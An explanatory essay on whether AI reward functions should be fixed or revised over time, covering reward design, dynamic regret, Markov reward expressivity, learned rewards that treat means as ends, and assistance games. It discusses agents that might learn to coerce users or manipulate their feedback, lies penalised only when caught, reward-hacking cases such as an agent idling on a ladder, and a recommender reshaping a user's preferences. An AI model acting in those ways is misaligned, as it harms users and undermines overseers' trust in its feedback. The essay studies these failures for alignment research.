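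Another commenter thought that an agent would form its values while it was still too weak to coerce anybody. Any attempt would earn negative feedback, so the agent wouldn't learn to value coercion. Byrnes compared this to claiming that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could never discover a queen sacrifice because it would learn early on that losing its queen is bad. A good learner keeps exploring strategies. The comparison favours Byrnes a little too much, since a chess program can lose its queen in millions of practice games without lasting harm, whereas an agent that tries to coerce its users may get only one attempt. It would have to work out in advance that coercion would succeed, which is the kind of planning Byrnes expects of future agents.

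A third objection was that people could work on the problem step by step before any agent could cause irreversible harm. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, let alone one that developers can find in time.

A commenter also asked what to do if the world changes faster than people can edit the reward. Byrnes had no firm plan. He suggested giving AI systems social and moral drives that people are happy with, then accepting whatever the systems come to want after learning and reflection, as each generation does with the next. The commenter replied that this is acceptable only if the next generation can't do anything irreversible, and that advancing technology will soon make irreversible actions possible. Byrnes defended the idea only as possibly the least bad option. People would decide once which drives to trust instead of continually revising the reward.

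### What reward design would need

Byrnes wants more researchers to study reward functions themselves. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He illustrates the difficulty of designing one with a penalty for lying, which in practice penalises getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies it detects.

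In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks human social instincts work differently, because a thought can be rewarding or unpleasant in itself. He would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in return for a drink for his spouse, even if nobody could find out, because thinking about the victims would feel bad immediately. An artificial version would need to read some of the agent's thoughts from its internal workings and use them to calculate the reward.

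Byrnes also suggests that the brain limits when this part of its reward system can learn. On his hypothesis, it learns to recognise other people when they are physically present, and applies what it has learned, without updating it, when they are absent. If it did update at those times, it might learn that harming absent people has no unpleasant consequences. A reward that revises itself continually could lose something valuable in this way, so designers may have to decide which experiences it should learn from. Byrnes acknowledges that pausing updates causes its own problems, including the difficulty of extending old concepts to new situations, which also concerned Armstrong.

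The neuroscience is still speculative, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data. He asks, more modestly, for a family of reward functions that contains at least some good ones. Trial and error could then set the strength of each drive. Even this would be hard, because the test environment would differ from the real world. For example, an agent might turn out to feel compassion for other AI systems but not for people.

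A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any single number can be a stable target for a very capable agent in an open-ended environment, because heavy optimisation pushes towards extreme solutions. The commenter sees the reward as only one part of the design, along with the agent's earlier training, limits on what it can do and tools for inspecting it. Byrnes defines the field of reward function design broadly, including both methods that infer rewards from human behaviour and rewards for curiosity.

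### Guidance for open-ended systems

Updates are difficult even if the agent doesn't resist them, because the designers have to predict what a new reward will lead to. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, examine searches that keep producing new agents or algorithms, as evolution keeps producing new species. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

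- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, such as a useful and safe general intelligence.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually favours, such as survival and reproduction in a simulated world.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, as people pursue food and sex.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually based directly on the goal. A classifier that should be accurate is rewarded for accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only a guess about what conditions will eventually produce something worthwhile. Evolution, for example, favoured reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results.

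Changing the incentive is a poor way to correct an open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues note that small changes to the starting conditions can have effects that seem impossible to predict, because the products of the search interact and build on one another. A designer who changes the reward for a fitness assistant can expect different recommendations the next day, but one who changes the rules of a simulated world may have to wait many generations to see the effect, and other things will have changed by then. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility that such searches have regularities designers could learn to exploit.

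Tighter control can also prevent good outcomes. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one where a central agency decides what they study. The free society makes more discoveries, including better weapons, while the controlled one may hardly progress. They also point out that people have used reason, which evolved because it helped them survive, to pursue goals such as justice that reproduction alone would not favour. An open-ended search might therefore produce something better than its designers specified, and strictly enforcing the specification would prevent that.

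Sheth and colleagues' safety condition adds a reason to keep revising the guidance. If a later, more novel artifact can fail where an earlier one passed, a system that keeps producing novel artifacts needs new tests and sometimes new criteria. But novelty also makes prediction harder, so designers may have to revise the guidance most often when they are least able to foresee the effects. Frequent revision keeps the guidance current, but it doesn't give designers the control they would have over a predictable system.

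### How often to update

Updating the reward also takes work, because people have to give feedback and developers have to retrain the system and check the result. A simple calculation, which does not describe any real system, illustrates the trade-off between this work and the harm from an outdated reward.

Suppose that the right target is a single number, such as the ideal temperature of a room, and that it moves steadily by $v$ per step. The agent aims at the target specified in its reward, which is correct just after an update. After $\tau$ steps the error is $v\tau$. If the harm is the square of the error and updates come every $k$ steps, the average harm per step is

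$$\frac{1}{k}\int_0^k v^2\tau^2\, d\tau = \frac{v^2k^2}{3}$$

If each update costs $c$, in the same units as the harm, the total cost per step is

$$J(k) = \frac{v^2k^2}{3} + \frac{c}{k}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

$$k^* = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3c}{2v^2}}$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, this is about 11 steps:

| Steps between updates | Average harm | Cost of updating per step | Total |
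|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 11 | 0.0040 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.0133 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.0833 | 0.002 | 0.085 |

If the reward never changes, the average harm over 1,000 steps is about 33. Updating at every step is much better, but its total penalty, which combines updates and remaining error, is nearly eight times that of updating every 11 steps. At the best interval, updates account for two thirds of the total penalty and the remaining error for one third. If the target moves eight times as fast, the best interval falls to a quarter of its length and the total penalty quadruples.

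If the target takes a random step of 0.01 up or down each time, instead of moving steadily in one direction, the steps partly cancel out and the best interval rises to about 45.

Errors in the updates can matter more than how often the updates happen. Suppose unreliable user feedback makes each update miss the true target by 0.3, as often above as below. This adds 0.09 to the average harm whatever the interval, about seven times the entire average harm of updating every 11 steps without these errors. More frequent feedback would not answer Byrnes's objection either, because an agent that manipulates the feedback introduces an error into every update.

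### Dynamic regret

Reinforcement learning has a more general theory of the cost of keeping up with change, based on dynamic regret, the agent's total shortfall from the best choice at each moment. In the simplest case there is one state and $K$ actions, and action $a$ has an average reward $R_t(a)$ between 0 and 1 at time $t$. If the agent chooses $a_t$, its dynamic regret over $T$ steps is

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\max_a R_t(a) - R_t(a_t)\right)$$

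No agent can do well if the rewards change completely at every step, so the theory limits the total change to a variation budget $V_T$:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_a \left|R_t(a) - R_{t-1}(a)\right| \le V_T$$

One way to cope with change is to discard everything learned so far at regular intervals and start again. Suppose the agent does this every $\Delta$ steps. Within each block, standard learning methods fall short of the best single action by a total of about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. That single action may also stop being the best, but at any step this can cost no more than about twice the variation within the block. Adding up the blocks gives a bound of roughly

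$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{\Delta}} + 2\Delta V_T$$

Short blocks increase the first term because the agent keeps having to relearn, and long blocks increase the second because it relies on outdated experience. The best block length leads to a standard bound on dynamic regret, of order

$$(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

With 4 actions, a million steps and a variation budget of 10, this bound is about 34,000, or 0.034 per step. If the total change stays limited, the average regret shrinks as the agent continues. But if the rewards keep changing at a steady rate $v$, the budget grows to $vT$ and the bound on average regret settles at about $(Kv)^{1/3}$, so it doesn't guarantee that the average regret will approach zero. Bounds for problems with many states include further terms, because the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state.

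These results assume that the agent observes the true reward for each action it takes, perhaps with noise, so its rewards contain evidence of any change. A fixed proxy removes that evidence. After the thieves arrive, the delivery robot's dynamic regret is zero when measured by its proxy score, but its proxy loss is 8 an hour.

Silver and Sutton's agent would be somewhere in between, because it would see the measured signals constantly but receive the user's rating only now and then. Suppose it acts every minute and the user rates it once a day. Even if the rating is completely accurate, what the user wants can change 1,440 times as much between ratings as it does in a minute. The bound on average regret then rises by a factor of about 11, the cube root of 1,440. If the rating is inaccurate, or the agent has learned to influence it, the bound applies only to the rating and not to what the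 user wants.

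## Whether a changing reward is a fixed reward over a larger state

Updating a reward takes work and can add errors of its own, so a fixed reward that never needed updating would be very useful. In one sense such a reward always exists. Suppose residents welcome night deliveries until day 60 and dislike them afterwards. The delivery robot's designer could write one reward for each period, or a single reward that takes the date into account. For any sequence of rewards $R_t$, the single reward is

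$$\bar{R}\big((s,t),\, a\big) = R_t(s,a)$$

The state now includes the date, and $\bar{R}$ never changes. Adding time, history or a person's current preferences to the description of the state is called state augmentation. The homeostatic reward is built the same way, with the body's needs in place of the date.

A defender of fixed rewards can also point out that rewards tend to outlast policies. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, if the lift moves, the policy "turn left at the lift" fails, but a reward for reaching flat 12 still applies. Zheng and colleagues also found that the reward outlasted the policy when they reversed the agent's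 movements.

Finally, people's wishes may seem to change when only the way to satisfy them has changed. Suppose residents turned against night deliveries because the landlord replaced the carpets with tiles and the robot began to wake them. They wanted both their parcels and their sleep all along, so a reward for both would have been correct before and after the switch to tiles, which changed only the transition rule.

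### What the rewriting leaves to the designer

The formula for $\bar{R}$ works for any sequence of rewards, so it doesn't help the robot's designer find the right one. On day 1, the designer must fill in the values for day 60. A designer who doesn't expect the residents to change their minds will enter the old values, and the proxy loss will be the same as if the state didn't include the date.

The agent can't easily fill the gap from experience either, because each date occurs only once and so it never visits the same augmented state twice. It can learn about tomorrow only by assuming that tomorrow resembles some earlier day. That assumption worked for Zheng and colleagues' regular swaps, but adding dates to the prompts did not help in Son and colleagues' tests.

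Histories are even harder to handle because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories after 20 steps. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

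The designer could avoid forecasting by writing a reward that refers to people's current wishes, such as "score each delivery by what the residents want at the time". This rule stays fixed even though the scores it gives vary with those wishes. But somebody has to keep measuring what the residents want, and each new measurement changes the robot's scores just as a reward update would. The robot may also plan for changes in the residents' wishes, including changes it can cause.

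Such a reward also has to specify whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues consider the suggestion that one could simply put a person's preferences into the state. They reply that a single step may then contain two sets of preferences, those the person has when it begins and those they have when it ends. Bob, the user whom conspiracy theories turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how much the choice can matter. With the numbers from the earlier example, two steps would score as follows:

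| Preferences that score each step | Do nothing twice | Show conspiracy theories twice |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has when the step begins | 20 | 0 |
| Those Bob has when the step ends | 20 | 200 |

Both rows use a fixed reward over a state that includes Bob's preferences, but the two rewards favour opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues conclude that augmenting the state either leaves the objective undetermined or means choosing one arbitrarily, usually the real-time reward.

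They also prove a version of the defender's claim. Let $U(\xi)$ be any rule that scores a complete history $\xi$. Put the whole history into the state, and set the reward to $U(\xi)$ at the last step and zero at every other step. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies as under $U$. So a changing reward can always become a fixed one once somebody has chosen $U$, but the theorem doesn't help with choosing $U$.

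The designer also cannot count on recovering one true reward from a person's changing judgements. A learning method would need a correct model of the person's biases, and Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that learning those biases is impossible in general.

### Goals that no reward can express

The defender also assumes that a reward can express what people want. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Most work in reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

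Abel and colleagues studied which tasks a Markov reward can express, where a task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies strictly better than all the others.

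A smaller case shows why. Suppose the delivery robot visits two floors, and residents want it to ring the bell on exactly one of them. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for its rewards on the two floors. The total score of the two acceptable policies is

$$[r_1(\text{ring}) + r_2(\text{quiet})] + [r_1(\text{quiet}) + r_2(\text{ring})]$$

The two unacceptable policies, ringing on both floors and ringing on neither, add up the same four numbers. Their average score therefore equals that of the acceptable policies, so they can't both score lower than every acceptable policy.

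State augmentation solves this problem. If the state on the second floor includes what the robot did on the first, the designer can give the robot a point for doing the opposite. Knowing what to add is difficult. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, so a designer can use it to detect that the state is missing something. However, the algorithm needs an exact description of the environment, which designers normally lack when the environment is open-ended. The paper leaves that case to future work.

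Inexpressible tasks don't seem rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

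Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and begin with four standard conditions from decision theory:

- Completeness: the preferences rank every pair of options, though they may rank them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
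- Independence: a preference for A over B survives if one mixes both with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that preferences that meet these conditions correspond to a utility $u$ for each history. The reward for a step $x$ after history $h$ can then be $u(h \cdot x) - u(h)$, the utility that the step adds. This is a fixed reward over histories, but Bowling and colleagues point out that computing it may require remembering everything that has happened.

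A Markov reward requires one more condition. In terms of utility, putting a step $x$ in front of two possible futures $A$ and $B$ must multiply the difference between them by a factor that depends only on $x$:

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(x) \le 1$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient. Because $\gamma(x)$ can't be negative, an earlier step can shrink a preference between two futures but can't reverse it. The two bells break this condition because the better choice on the second floor is the opposite of the one made on the first.

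A fixed reward also fails when people change their minds. Residents might welcome night deliveries until they have a baby, then object to them. If every later state records the baby, a night delivery to that flat becomes a different step with its own reward. State augmentation therefore works if the designer can identify everything that might reverse a preference, which is difficult in an open-ended environment.

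Some goals break the earlier conditions, and for these even a complete history is not enough. Suppose a recommender system must earn as much as it can without lowering expected well-being. Option A earns 1 and leaves well-being unchanged. Option B earns 5 but lowers well-being by 2, so the rule prefers A. Option C earns nothing and raises well-being by 2. A coin flip between A and C earns 0.5 on average, while a coin flip between B and C earns 2.5 and leaves expected well-being unchanged. The rule now prefers the gamble with B, which violates independence. (Carroll and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only objectives that maximise an expected score.)

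The designer could approximate the rule by giving well-being a weight in the reward. But the right weight depends on which options are available, so the chosen weight could become wrong whenever the environment adds an option.

Completeness can also fail. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't encode goals whose parts are incomparable. If there is no fact about whether satisfying Bob's usual self matters more than satisfying Bob the conspiracy theorist, any single reward imposes a ranking that isn't in his preferences.

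### When a reward pays for the means

A reward that scores only lasting ends would stay accurate through many changes, but the usual ways of learning rewards don't reliably produce one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. An assistant that learns to reward vegetables will keep cooking them after a healthy ice cream appears, even if the person would much prefer the ice cream.

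Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example of how badly this can go. The agent begins in a waiting state with a reward of 0. At each step it can try to move to the means state, which has a reward of −1, and it succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. From the means state, it can stay for any number of steps or move to the end state, which has a large reward $M$ and leads back to the waiting state.

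The best policy is always to move. One round trip takes $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$, so the average reward per step is

$$r_* = \frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon + 2} = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

Let $M = 100$, and suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1. The proxy then works or fails depending on $\epsilon$:

| Per step | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
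|---|---|---|
| Proxy score of always moving | 8.75 | 1.03 |
| Proxy score of staying at the means | 5 | 5 |
| Worth of always moving | 8.25 | 0.97 |
| Worth of the policy with the top proxy score | 8.25 | −1 |
| Proxy loss | 0 | 1.97 |

A designer who tested this proxy at $\epsilon = 0.1$ would see perfect behaviour. If opportunities to move on later became ten times as rare, the same proxy would lead the agent to stay at the means forever, the worst possible outcome. The agent's behaviour switches when $\epsilon$ falls below 1/19. The intended reward stays the same throughout, so only the environment has drifted, and the proxy fails because it rewards a means.

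Learned rewards can easily contain this error because people look ahead when they choose. In Marklund and colleagues' model, people compare two moves from the same state and judge each by the long-run value of the state it leads to. The learning method assumes that they judge each move by that state's immediate reward, so with enough comparisons, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant.

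At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the long-run values are 0 for waiting, 82.5 for the means and 91.75 for the end. An agent that treats these values as rewards earns 82.5 per step by staying at the means and about 14.5 by moving, so this reward fails even if nothing changes. The values also depend on the transition rule, since the means is worth 82.5 when it reliably leads to the end. If it stopped doing so, it would be worth less than waiting, but the learned reward would still be 82.5.

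Marklund and colleagues mix a share $\beta$ of long-run value into the true reward and prove that for any $\beta$ above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. When $\beta$ is 10%, their proof works whenever $M$ exceeds 900 and $\epsilon$ is below 1/30.

The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for real systems. They suggest the danger is greatest where the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because it received reward for being close to success. In another experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to ride in circles.

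Removing all rewards for intermediate steps has a drawback too, because these rewards can make learning much faster, as Singh and colleagues showed with their box-opening agents. But the rewards rely on those steps continuing to lead to the goal.

### Two doors

A learned reward can also absorb the environment through the agent's actions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the general form of a shaping reward. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, and let $s'$ be the state that follows $s$. The best policy stays the same if the reward becomes

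$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An observer who sees only good behaviour generally can't tell $r$ from $\hat{r}$. This is harmless if the reward function depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But if it depends only on the current state and action, it must have an assumption about where each action leads built into it.

Consider a robot in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen, which has a reward of 10 and ends the task. The right door leads to an empty yard, which also ends it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 0. A method that watches people go left might learn a reward of 9 for choosing the left door and 0 for everything else. (This is the shaped version of the true reward, with $\Phi$ equal to 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.) Now swap the two rooms:

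| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| True value before the swap | 9 | 0 |
| Value under the learned reward before the swap | 9 | 0 |
| True value after the swap | 0 | 9 |
| Value under the learned reward after the swap | 9 | 0 |

The learned reward was exactly right in the old building, but in the new building it sends the robot into the yard. A reward of 10 for being in the kitchen would have led the robot through the correct door. The delivery robot's reward for each drop has the same flaw as the learned reward.

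Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every transition rule in a given set. They prove that a reward can be disentangled from all transition rules only if it depends on the state alone. Their method therefore learns a reward with two parts, a term that depends only on the state and a shaping term. The shaping term can absorb the features of the training environment, and the designer keeps only the state term. In their experiments, rewards learned this way still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes to the environment, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

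This is good evidence for Ng and Russell's view that rewards can transfer, as long as the learning method keeps the environment out of them. But a reward that depends only on the state can still fail to transfer, as the proxy in the three-state example did when $\epsilon$ changed. Fu and colleagues' guarantee requires the learned reward to reproduce, in training, how much better each action is than the alternatives, not just which action is best. It also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that people still want the same thing.

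### A fixed objective that the agent has to learn

Assistance games fall between fixing the reward and revising it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a prior, $P_0$, over its possible values.

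The robot's objective is therefore fixed, but its estimate of that objective changes as it watches the person. In the designs discussed so far, a developer has to notice that the reward is wrong and revise it. This robot has a reason to keep learning what the person wants, because a better estimate helps it earn more reward. Inverse reward design applied the same idea to a reward that an engineer had written.

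Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can treat the game as a single-agent problem whose hidden state combines $s$ and $\theta$. In this sense an assistance game is also a fixed reward over a larger state, but the robot can't see $\theta$, and the designer doesn't need to know it in advance.

One of their examples shows why the person has a reason to teach. A person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ is above a half, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this to mean that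 $\theta$ is close to a half, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

However, $\theta$ is static in the original model, so the robot treats old and new evidence alike. Suppose the residents report once a day whether night deliveries are welcome, and each report is right nine times in ten, so it changes the odds by a factor of nine. If the residents change their minds after 100 favourable reports, the robot will need 100 complaints before it considers the two possibilities equally likely.

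A robot that allows for a 1% chance of change each day would adapt much faster. After the same 100 reports, three complaints in a row would make it about 90% confident that night deliveries were unwelcome. But it would become just as confident if the three complaints were mistaken.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the person's private information differ from round to round, and gives efficient algorithms for both players. But if the robot's actions in one round can affect what the person wants in the next, the designer again has to decide whose evaluation counts.

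### When the true objective is not among the hypotheses

Like inverse reward design, an assistance game can go wrong if the robot's hypotheses include nothing close to the truth. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes. More evidence can only shift the robot's confidence among the wrong hypotheses, usually towards the one that best predicts the person's behaviour.

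Suppose the delivery robot considers only two hypotheses, that residents care about lost parcels or that they don't. In fact they care about noise. On 20 of 50 evenings, a resident stops the robot at the entrance and takes the parcels. The robot expects this on 30% of evenings if residents care about lost parcels and on 10% if they don't. Starting from even odds, it favours the first hypothesis by nearly two million to one after the 50 evenings. It then rings every bell to make sure nothing gets lost, which makes more noise.

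The robot would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because its preferred hypothesis predicted about 15 interventions and 20 is not surprising enough to rule that hypothesis out. It is almost certain, so it also expects to learn very little from asking. The robots in Hadfield-Menell's experiment with missing features became confidently wrong in a similar way.

A larger set of hypotheses makes this less likely. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used about ten possible rewards or fewer, while its environment has about $10^{400}$. But even a set that large contains only variations on what its designers thought to represent, and an open-ended environment can add something that none of those rewards describes.

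Another precaution is for the robot to stop when it no longer understands what the person is doing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that loses "situational confidence" after certain human actions and chooses not to act. This would help when every hypothesis fits badly, but not in the bell-ringing example, where a wrong hypothesis fits fairly well.

### What each side can claim

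Defenders of fixed rewards are right that a changing reward is compatible with a fixed one if the goal meets the conditions that Bowling and colleagues identify. They are also right that many apparent changes in what people want are changes in the means to the same end. A reward for delivering parcels and letting people sleep would still have worked after the new tiles were laid, and the robot could have learned from experience that it was waking people. Where designers can identify a stable end and measure it, they should reward that end and let the agent relearn the means.

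The advocate of updating can reply that none of this gives designers a reward they can safely leave alone. Designers don't know the future values of $R_t$, the rewards they learn from people tend to include means as well as ends, and an assistance game works only if its hypotheses come close to the truth. Someone also has to decide whose evaluation counts when a person changes. A designer who later adds babies to the state, or noise to the list of hypotheses, leaves the reward formula unchanged but still has to notice that something was missing and change what the robot pursues.
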